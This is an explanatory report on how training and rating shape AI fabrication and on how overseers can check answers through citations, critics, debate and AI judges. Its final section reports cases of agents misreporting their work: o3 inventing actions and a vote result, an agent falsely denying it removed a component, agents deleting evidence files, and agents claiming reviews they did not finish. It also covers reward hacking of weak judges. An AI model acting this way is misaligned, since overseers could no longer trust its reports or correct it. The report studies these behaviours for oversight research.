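Their pilot study suggests that rewarding grounded answers can make a model less accurate. They had a small Llama 2 model write biographies and used FActScore to measure the share of claims that were correct. The model scored 39% from memory and 55% when it could consult retrieved documents. A version trained only to imitate the better-informed biographies scored 36%. The version trained to prefer them to the ones written from memory scored 24% and made about 35 wrong claims per biography, up from about 24.

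Lin and colleagues think the training taught the model to produce information it didn't have. In the bridge case, raters with the report would rightly prefer the 3 mm answer to "I can't find the report", but a model trained on that choice without seeing the report may likewise just learn to supply a measurement. Preference data should therefore record what the model could see when it answered. When Lin and colleagues compared only biographies the model had written from memory, and trained it to prefer those with the higher FActScore, it made slightly fewer wrong claims and more correct ones, and scored 42%.

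For the full method, they used a much larger Llama 2 model and first separated requests that need facts, such as a history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual requests, a second reward model split each answer into atomic claims, retrieved evidence and calculated the percentage that were correct. The trained model's FActScore was 5.6 points higher than with ordinary training. On general instructions, its answers won 51.2% of automatic comparisons, so the gain in accuracy didn't make it noticeably less helpful.

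The trained models also gave less detail on unfamiliar subjects. The engineer would want that from a model without the report, but scoring by the percentage of correct claims can encourage models to leave out too much. An answer with 18 correct claims out of 20 scores 90%, while one with three safe claims scores 100%. The wear answer makes a single claim that most reports would support, so it could get full marks.

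Counting claims instead of taking a percentage fixes this but rewards padding. Suppose each supported claim adds 1 point and each unsupported claim subtracts 3. The long answer now scores 18 − 6 = 12 and the short one scores 3. The model can also gain a point for each easy claim it adds, such as that the bridge has piers or that an inspector visited it.

One way to discourage both tricks is to reward specificity. A supported claim could earn −log₂(s) points, where s is the share of similar reports it would fit. In the imagined hundred reports, "the piers show wear" fits 95 and earns 0.07 points, "a pier is cracked" fits 30 and earns 1.7, and a claim that gives the crack's width and identifies the pier fits one and earns 6.6. The penalty has to grow with the reward, though. If every unsupported claim lost a flat 3 points, a detailed guess would be worth making at 31% confidence instead of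 75%. Someone would also have to estimate s, and a project may only be able to do this roughly, with a version of the question from the rating task ("Would this sentence fit another document equally well?").

### Reward models that read the source

A reward model can check for support only if it receives the source along with the answer. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *RAG-Reward* for answers based on supplied documents. For each of 35,000 training pairs, OpenAI's o3-mini compared two answers on hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and, for one of the three tasks, attribution to the source. It then chose the better answer, giving more weight to hallucination and comprehensiveness. The comprehensiveness criterion should penalize the wear answer for leaving out the report's information about the crack, and the verbosity criterion should penalize padding.

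Many of the general reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested were more than 90% accurate on chat, safety and reasoning, but the best general model averaged only 76% on source-based answers, and 71% on questions answered from web pages. The purpose-built model exceeded 80%, and they report that training a language model with it improved the language model's answers.

These accuracy figures measure agreement with o3-mini, so they are only as reliable as its labels. Human annotators agreed with o3-mini on 81% of 300 pairs. When o3-mini reviewed its own earlier choices, it upheld 97% of them, but this is weak evidence because it could see those choices. A reward model that reproduces such labels will also accept any fabrications that o3-mini missed.

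Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by making the losing answers themselves. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer questions with and without relevant passages, and labelled the answer with passages the winner. They also had a model split a good answer into claims, corrupt each claim in a believable way and recombine them. They ranked the corrupted version below both of the others. In the bridge example, this method would turn the 3 mm answer into something like the 7 mm answer, and developers would know in advance which one to label the loser.

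Rosset and colleagues trained only a scoring model, so their results don't show how training on such pairs would affect a language model. Lin and colleagues' pilot is a reason to be cautious about the first kind of pair if the model being trained can't see the passages. The corrupted pairs seem safer because both answers are equally detailed, so neither can score higher just for having more detail.

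### Correcting for length and style

Another approach keeps the raters' choices and removes the part that style explains. A developer can do this with the extended Bradley–Terry model that Miroyan and colleagues used to measure voters' taste for length:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ[L(A) − L(B)])

Here L is an answer's length and γ is how strongly raters favour length, whatever else the answer contains. The developer estimates r and γ together, then trains the language model on r alone. Suppose raters choose the 7 mm answer over an honest hedge 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and the 7 mm answer is one unit longer on Miroyan and colleagues' scale. Their length coefficient of 0.334 would explain most of that gap, and the remaining 0.07 would mean raters chose the 7 mm answer 52% of the time.

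This treats length as worthless, but some answers are longer because they explain more. Fein and Lamparth's experiments showed that overcorrection can also penalise long correct answers or make a model overconfident. Most importantly, no correction for style can distinguish an answer that reports a 3 mm crack from an otherwise identical one that reports a 7 mm crack.

Rosset and colleagues dealt with style through their choice of training pairs. They used popular answers to related questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, as the losing answers. These are as long and polished as good answers but address a different question. For example, a well-written account of the neighbouring bridge would lose to a plain account of the right one. This works like a mismatch control, but for training instead of testing.

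Agreement with raters is a poor way to judge whether such methods work. Picking the longer answer matched 56.7% of the choices made by WebGPT's raters. One of Rosset and colleagues' small models matched 57.6% before they added the pairs with corrupted facts and 55.4% afterwards. The drop is slight and may be noise, but a developer who kept only changes that raised agreement would have discarded those pairs.

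### Rating after the consequences

In the bluffing formula, d depends partly on when people rate the answer. An engineer who rates the 7 mm answer on reading it may catch the invention 40% of the time. Once a crew has been to pier 3 and found nothing, the engineer will almost certainly know the answer was invented. If d rises to 0.95, the bluff scores 1 − 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.34, and the hedge scores higher even without a penalty. Collecting ratings at this later point is called hindsight feedback.

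Waiting for real outcomes before rating answers is slow, and many answers have no visible consequences. Developers can shorten the wait by showing raters a simulated outcome. If an answer invents a crack in pier 3, someone with the inspection report could write, "The crew went to pier 3 and found no crack," before the rater scores the answer. But whoever or whatever writes the simulation has to know the correct answer. A model without the report may well write that the crew found the crack.

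A rating given in hindsight also depends on how an answer turned out, which is different from whether it was grounded. If the inspector miscounted the piers, the 3 mm answer sends the crew to the wrong place and gets a bad rating even though it reported section 4 faithfully. The date in the 7 mm answer doesn't affect the crew's work and would probably go unnoticed. The wear answer does well because a visit to a bridge is unlikely to contradict it. The engineer would have to rate how much an answer helped as well as whether it turned out to be true.

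### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, each with a short, exact answer such as a name or number. Models get no documents or search tools, and the instructions say that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the two main measures are

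net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each error, as Kalai and colleagues' rule does with a threshold of 0.5. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models when the benchmark came out. A true but imprecise answer, such as "25" when the right figure is 24.8, also scores 0, so the net score does not favor a safe approximation over a refusal.

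When a model fails to answer a question correctly, it has given a wrong answer, a partial answer or no answer. The hallucination rate is the share of these cases in which it gave a wrong answer. The table combines figures for OpenAI's models from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, with October figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the medium-effort result from the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Effort is how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

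| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, not among all its answers. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the leaderboard with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so even the leading model usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one.

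Whether this is a good record depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose another model gets 50% right and 2% wrong, and abstains on the rest. If each error loses one point, Fable scores 67 and the other model 48. With a three-point penalty, they score 43 and 44, and with a nine-point penalty, −29 and 32. An engineer deciding whether to close a lane might reasonably choose the other model, even though it gets fewer answers right.

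A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, because a model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question that is difficult for it. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1% for another small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

The spread does show that frequent guessing isn't an unavoidable result of making models more capable. OpenAI's own models changed a great deal within one generation. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. (The 51% can't be compared with the later 59%, because the benchmark has since dropped questions that had become too easy.)

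The benchmark measures only the outcome, so it is much harder to say what caused the differences. A company might have rewarded abstention, changed its preference data or done something else. Training can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. The models are also guessing on different questions. Fable answers 79% correctly, and it may have enough information about the rest to give wrong answers with high confidence.

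AA-Omniscience also tests one fact at a time, with an instruction that the model may decline. Someone who asks for a summary of a bridge's condition usually gives no such instruction, and a model that would decline to give the inspection date when asked only for that might still invent one in the summary.

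## When AI help and citations improve an overseer's judgment

Even a model that rarely guesses will sometimes make up a crack, and the engineer usually sees only the model's answer. A second AI system could help the engineer check that answer by finding the relevant passages in the inspection report, explaining whether the answer is right, or listing possible errors. Two models could also argue for different answers and let the engineer choose. All of these methods save some reading, but all except finding passages give the engineer more text written by a model, which may also contain fabrications.

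### Passages or an explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the first two kinds of help. Its 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, judged whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to judge. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs that a search program had picked from Wikipedia. A third saw a verdict and short explanation from ChatGPT, which had received the same paragraphs.

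People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. They were also much quicker with explanations, taking one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and on those its explanations made people less accurate. The table shows people's accuracy in each case.

| Help | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
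|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Those who recognized a wrong explanation mostly did so by noticing that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave facts that confirmed it. Overseers may not be able to rely on such contradictions, since the model that Wen and colleagues trained contradicted itself less often after training.

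Seeing arguments for both sides protected people from ChatGPT's mistakes but helped them much less when it was right. People took the longest, 2.7 minutes per claim, when they saw both the explanation and the passages, and they didn't do significantly better than with passages alone. With so few people in each group, only the larger differences in the table are reliable.

Whether explanations beat passages depends on how often the model is right. If that probability is p, explanations give higher accuracy when

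0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 0.70. ChatGPT, at 78%, was only just above that point. A current model may be well above it, so its explanations could win on average while still misleading people about most of its mistakes.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 162 people. Participants checked facts that a model had extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place, using the full article, three retrieved passages or a model's explanation. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had matched them to the right answers in level of detail. The last four columns are calculated from the paper's figures for average accuracy and how often people accepted an answer.

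| Help | Seconds per answer | Correct verdicts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| Three passages | 33 | 83% | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Explanation | 25 | 81% | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

Sensitivity (d′) is nearly the same in all three rows, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. The explanations mainly changed response bias (c), making people accept almost everything. The false approval rate more than doubled compared with the full article, and people also put more trust in the AI that produced the answers.

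The study's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they instructed that AI to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway. An AI told to look for mistakes would probably have misled fewer people.

Short passages can also leave out evidence that people need. In Si and colleagues' study, the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of claims, and people did worse when something was missing. One passage can confirm a 3 mm crack at pier 2, but checking "no other defect in the piers" requires reading everything the report says about piers. Similarly, Irons and colleagues found that the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy for simple answers, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly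 better than those with an explanation.

Explanations can also help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this on questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. People who saw only the model's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also read its explanation got 72.5%, more than the 60% the model got alone. Those who read the explanation overruled 47.5% of the model's mistakes, a higher share than with any other kind of help. An LSAT question usually contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning, but an engineer without the report has nothing to check an explanation of the 7 mm answer against.

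That difference may explain much of the conflict between studies. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check reduced their reliance on wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes attempts to make people think harder before accepting an answer, which reduced excessive reliance but didn't make people better at knowing when to rely on the model.

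### Why a wrong explanation is convincing

An explanation adds more specific detail, which is what made the 7 mm answer attractive. A model defending a correct answer can take those details from the report, but a model defending a wrong one has to invent details that fit the mistake, perhaps that pier 3 carries the heaviest load. The engineer may then take the agreement between the two inventions as evidence that the answer is right.

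Arguments can sway people even on subjects they know well. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* with common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. For "bedroom", it argued that bedrooms are private and quiet, and also that many people share one. People read one or both arguments, then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 to 5.

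In the set of questions about social situations, the average rating was 4.10 for right answers and 2.34 for wrong ones when people read no argument. When they read an argument in favour of the answer, wrong answers rose to 2.81 and right ones fell to 3.84, so the gap between them shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03. In the other set, on general common sense, the gap shrank from 1.94 to 1.05. Reading arguments for and against also left a smaller gap than reading none.

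Palta and colleagues suggest that ratings for right answers fell because defending something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. There may be more mundane reasons: ratings near the top of the scale have little room to rise, and the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. For the social questions, the overall shift after favourable arguments also fell just short of statistical significance. The rise in ratings for wrong answers matters more here, and it was nearly the same size in both sets.

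### Critics that list errors

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to review programs written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quotes part of a program and comments on what is wrong with it. To test it, contractors planted subtle bugs in the programs, much like seeded items.

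CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and reviews with more comments tended to include more real bugs and more imaginary ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review and could edit it wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. These joint reviews contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unaided people.

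McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic found a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer along with the critic's comments. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters looked at "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and contractors might also have lowered some ratings because of faults the critic invented.

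For the engineer, a useful criticism would be "Section 4 puts the crack at pier 2, not pier 3", which takes seconds to check. A critic without the report might object that cracks rarely form at pier 3, which sounds informed and may be another invention. Suppose a critic flags 80% of fabricated answers and 30% of grounded ones. An engineer who rejects everything it flags has a d′ of 1.37. If the engineer checks each flag against the report, keeps all the real ones and dismisses two-thirds of the false alarms, d′ rises to 2.12. (These numbers are made up, and a real engineer would dismiss some real faults too.)

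A more recent study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), suggests that people can get this benefit without rejecting too much. People who used an AI assistant to check court cases against seven requirements were more accurate than both unaided people and the assistant alone. They also didn't accept substantially fewer valid cases than unaided people did, so the gain didn't come just from being stricter.

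### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, assuming that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If one debater defended the 7 mm answer, its opponent would have a strong incentive to mention section 4.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model could read the story, and each argued for a different answer over three rounds. The human judges couldn't see the story, but software marked each quotation that matched it word for word. In comparison sessions, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the rest.

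Judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. In the research that supplied the questions, people who could read the stories got 89% right, though Khan and colleagues expected a somewhat higher figure on the clear-cut questions they had selected. Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues dropped every verdict with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

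The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win. AI judges then became less accurate with a single adviser, because selecting for approval helped advisers defend wrong answers, much as training on ratings might. The judges became more accurate in debates, where the same selection helped the side arguing for the correct answer more than its opponent.

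The result depends on the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified evidence, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right. The judges also knew that one of the two answers was correct, whereas an engineer may face two debaters who are both wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text, on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

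This is weaker support for debate than the title suggests. The percentages correspond to 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. The final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the judges' accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing between the two options. The judges in the debate group also started ten points below those with an adviser, which left them more room to improve. Carro and colleagues got better results by combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another didn't improve the results further.

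### What a citation is worth

Citations are the cheapest form of help, because they come with the answer. Two measures describe their quality:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / claims that need a source

Suppose a chatbot answers that the inspector found a 3 mm crack at pier 2, logged it on 14 March and found no other defect in the piers. It cites section 4 for each of these claims, then adds without a citation that the bridge can carry heavy lorries. Section 4 supports the crack and the absence of other defects but gives no date. Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Two of the four claims have a supporting citation, so recall is 50%. If the chatbot had cited section 4 only for the crack, precision would be 100% and recall 25%, and that one citation might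 make the other three claims look researched too.

Neither measure tells us whether anyone opens the source. If the chatbot adds "section 4" to the 7 mm answer, an engineer who doesn't open section 4 sees the same reassuring reference as in the 3 mm answer. The imaginary raters in the earlier test accepted 60% of fabrications without the source and 25% with it. If an engineer like them opens a share o of the citations, and each leads to the right passage, the false approval rate is

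0.60(1 − o) + 0.25o

Opening 10% of the citations lowers the rate only to 56.5%, and the true figure could be higher if an unopened citation itself adds trust, as in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. Opening 64% lowers the rate to about 38%.

People open sources when checking is their task. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 crowdworkers checked facts with an AI system that offered explanations and two passages of evidence. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarises the results, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Explanations didn't increase over-reliance in this study, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the passages to spot misleading explanations. This is more encouraging than Si and colleagues' result for passages and explanations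 together, but someone asking a chatbot a question at work may behave differently from a paid fact-checker.

Opening a citation also doesn't always show whether the claim is true. If the 7 mm answer cites section 6 and that section covers drainage, the engineer knows the citation is bad but not whether the crack exists. The next step is to search the rest of the report rather than ask the model for a better citation, since the model may just find a more convincing one.

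### Do AI judges fall for detail too?

An overseer with hundreds of answers to check may want another model to judge them. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models do this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged about 82% accuracy across texts with and without fabricated facts. When given the source and asked to find claims that contradicted or went beyond it, the model averaged about 83%. It missed 6% of the texts that contained such claims and wrongly flagged 29% of those that didn't.

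Perplexity Decider, a much cheaper model that returns only a verdict and a probability, had the same average accuracy as GPT-6 Sol on the second task but made the opposite errors. It missed 32% of the bad texts and raised false alarms on 3% of the good ones. An engineer who wants to avoid sending a crew to the wrong pier should prefer GPT-6 Sol, because it missed fewer bad texts.

Those figures don't show what misleads an AI judge, but Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) give some evidence in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that specific detail does. They asked models to judge whether texts were truthful or deceptive and explain why, then examined 86 hotel reviews for which a small Llama model had mentioned specificity. The model called 67 deceptive because they lacked detail, but 13 of these were truthful. It called the other 19 truthful because they were detailed, but 7 were fake.

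Detail was of some use as a clue, since the model was right about most of these reviews. But people who write fake reviews can invent details such as a view from the balcony, and real guests may write only two lines. The model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its verdict, so these counts are only suggestive. The sample doesn't include current models.

Palta and colleagues gave their arguments to 17 models as well as to people. Arguments for wrong answers raised OpenAI models' ratings of those answers by 0.88 and 1.03 points in the two sets of questions, about twice the rise among people. The models also raised their ratings of right answers, so the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers shrank by slightly less than it did for people.

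Fabricated evidence had a larger effect. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models false claims based on real news articles, with invented evidence such as expert statements and leaked reports. One model drafted the evidence, a second looked for conflicts with known facts, and a third rewrote it to remove them. Across the seven models, belief in the false claims rose by 93% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's belief rose from 1.94 to 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. With cruder evidence from an earlier method, it was 1.72, so the models didn't accept everything that looked like a source.

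A judge isn't always wrong to believe a claim more when evidence accompanies it. Wan and colleagues designed their evidence so that a model would find nothing to refute, and human experts rated 89.5% of it as credible. Still, an AI judge in the bridge case would also find nothing to refute if it saw an invented quotation from section 4 and couldn't open the report.

Models sometimes act on information they distrust. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five models rate the credibility of false notices, then asked them to carry out the payments and other actions the notices requested. Depending on the model, they complied with 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. A warning about misinformation reduced the share of false notices that Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of legitimate ones from 89% to 48%. The warning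 made the model more cautious, but its actions distinguished legitimate notices from false ones less well (d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4).

Debate has also helped AI judges less reliably than it has helped people. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on mathematics with a weaker AI judge quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors, and adding a critic as an opponent prevented this. According to the paper, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead, unless the training limits what the critic can do.

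### Choosing help for a decision

The cost of each kind of mistake should decide how much an overseer relies on an explanation. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and the engineer behaves like the people in Irons and colleagues' study. For every 100 answers, the results would be roughly these:

| Help | Wrong answers accepted, of 10 | Right answers rejected, of 90 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 2.6 | 8.2 | 76 |
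| Three passages | 1.9 | 14.3 | 55 |
| Explanation | 6.0 | 1.7 | 42 |

Compared with the full document, explanations let through about 3.3 more wrong answers and avoid 6.5 needless rejections. Leaving time aside, that is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer costs less than about twice as much as rejecting a right one. An engineer who is choosing which of 100 reports to read first could reasonably use explanations. One who may close a lane or send out a crew could not. (People may also be less suspicious when errors are rarer.)

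When time is short and a mistake would be costly, it makes sense to check only the claim the decision depends on by opening the passage behind it. For the lane closure, that claim is the location and width of the crack, and the engineer can check the date later. With more time, the engineer can search the whole report for every mention of the piers, then ask a critic for errors and check the passage it quotes for each. Reading the report before any explanation also seems sensible, though none of these experiments tested the order.

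If the engineer can't see the report but software can, a debate with verified quotations is the best-supported option. Several colleagues could judge the debate separately and combine their votes, which worked better than a single judge in Carro and colleagues' study. If neither the engineer nor the software has the report, more explanation only adds detail that neither can check. The engineer should then ask someone who has the report, or send the crew to inspect all the piers, not just the one the chatbot named.

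## How to check agents' reports and models' accounts of themselves

An engineer who doubts a claim about pier 2 can open the inspection report or send a crew. An AI agent's claim about work nobody watched, such as "I read all 40 inspection reports", is harder to check because the agent is the only source of information about that work unless other software recorded it.

The details in an agent's report also look like records. A line such as "40 files checked, 0 errors" may be a program's output, but a language model can write the same line without running any program. Models' descriptions of their own reasons and habits are even harder to check, because often no log or file could confirm them.

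### Actions that never happened

In 2025 the research group Transluce investigated OpenAI's model o3 before its release and found that it claimed to have taken actions it hadn't. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites this investigation and OpenAI's explanation that graders had rewarded attempts during training for looking successful.

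Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes another false report from o3, this one in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents with their own computers and a group chat pursue open-ended goals. Human onlookers asked the agents to vote on whether o3 should keep leading a project. When the onlookers asked for the result, o3 made one up in its own favour. Another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, looked at the votes and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3.

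An agent's own notes aren't a reliable record either. In the same project, the charity Heifer International turned down a tool that the agents had built. One agent told the others that the charity had "validated" it, and over dozens of emails this grew into claims that the charity had adopted the tool and was deploying it globally. One agent's notes contained both the rejection and the supposed validation, so anyone who checked the emails against only the note about validation would have found support for the emails.

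In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a component from a program while copying code from another project, then falsely told the programmer that it hadn't (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. The programmer could have settled the matter by comparing the code before and after the job, which is a better check than asking the agent again.

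Final reports can also leave out things the agent noticed. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) examined 62 trials in which agents triggered a security problem in a software project. The agents expressed some awareness of the risk in 46 trials, but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports. Some of those 13 falsely denied that an unwanted program had run. The files left at the end could also be misleading, because some agents had deleted or overwritten the file that showed what had happened, though independent logs still had the evidence.

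None of these cases requires judging whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. *MCAIR* (2026) defines the problem as a mismatch between two yes-or-no judgments. The first is whether the record of the work supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task. The second is whether the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is faithful when the two answers match, and overstates the work when it claims or strongly implies completion that the record doesn't support.

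### How often reports overstate the work

To measure overstatement, Smyth and colleagues had 12 models review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service, and explain what their review had covered. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers then compared each report with a record of what the model had opened, and counted a file as opened if the model had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

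Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap, and in the remaining 19.6% they admitted it. An AI judge sorted the reports into these groups, but the counts of unopened files came directly from the record.

The files contained planted defects, which worked like seeded items. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed even more, 77%, but anyone who read their reports would know to look further. An overseer may therefore be better off with an honest report than a false one, even if the work behind it is somewhat worse.

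These rates don't apply to every job, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding when simpler ones didn't reliably produce false reports. They also mention that OpenAI had tried to reduce o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody tested the same models without the training, so it may have helped a little, but it didn't solve the problem.

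Agents' reports from ordinary work are also unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the session records and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the figure may differ inside companies.

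Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. The researchers selected only cases that ended in an admission, so the sample can't show how often agents admit mistakes. In 69% of the claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work. One agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had been run on the old version. Another kept only the line of a program's output confirming that the program had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean", but a later check found an error.

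An overseer could easily miss errors like these. If the engineer looks in the log only to see whether a check took place, they will find that it did. They also have to find out what the check covered and whether its result supports the claim.

Users' complaints add examples of agents misreporting their actions, but they can't show how common this is, because people can't complain about mistakes they never discover. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that people had described online and found that 10.3% of them involved misreported actions. In one case, an agent left one of 15 files unchanged but reported that it had changed it, and the user discovered this only later.

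### Asking a model how it would behave

Before giving an agent a job, an overseer might ask it whether it would hide a mistake or give in to a user who insisted on a wrong figure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model's answers to such questions accurately describe that model.

They used nine behavioural evaluations covering demographic bias, giving in to pushback, ability, exploiting flaws in a reward, misuse and lying under pressure, breaking policies, and harmful actions by agents. The 12 model entries came from six companies. Six entries were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

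Each evaluation measured a model's behaviour under many conditions. In the one on pushback, the conditions were academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when a user disagreed. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between subjects perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track them at all. A model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored 0, because its predictions didn't show in which subjects it was more likely to abandon a correct answer.

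As their main control, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between each model's answers and its measured behaviour.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Direct self-reports were almost useless. Showing the model the exact items helped, but the general question worked just as well, and the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. The model evidently used the items to work out how an AI agent would behave and added little about itself.

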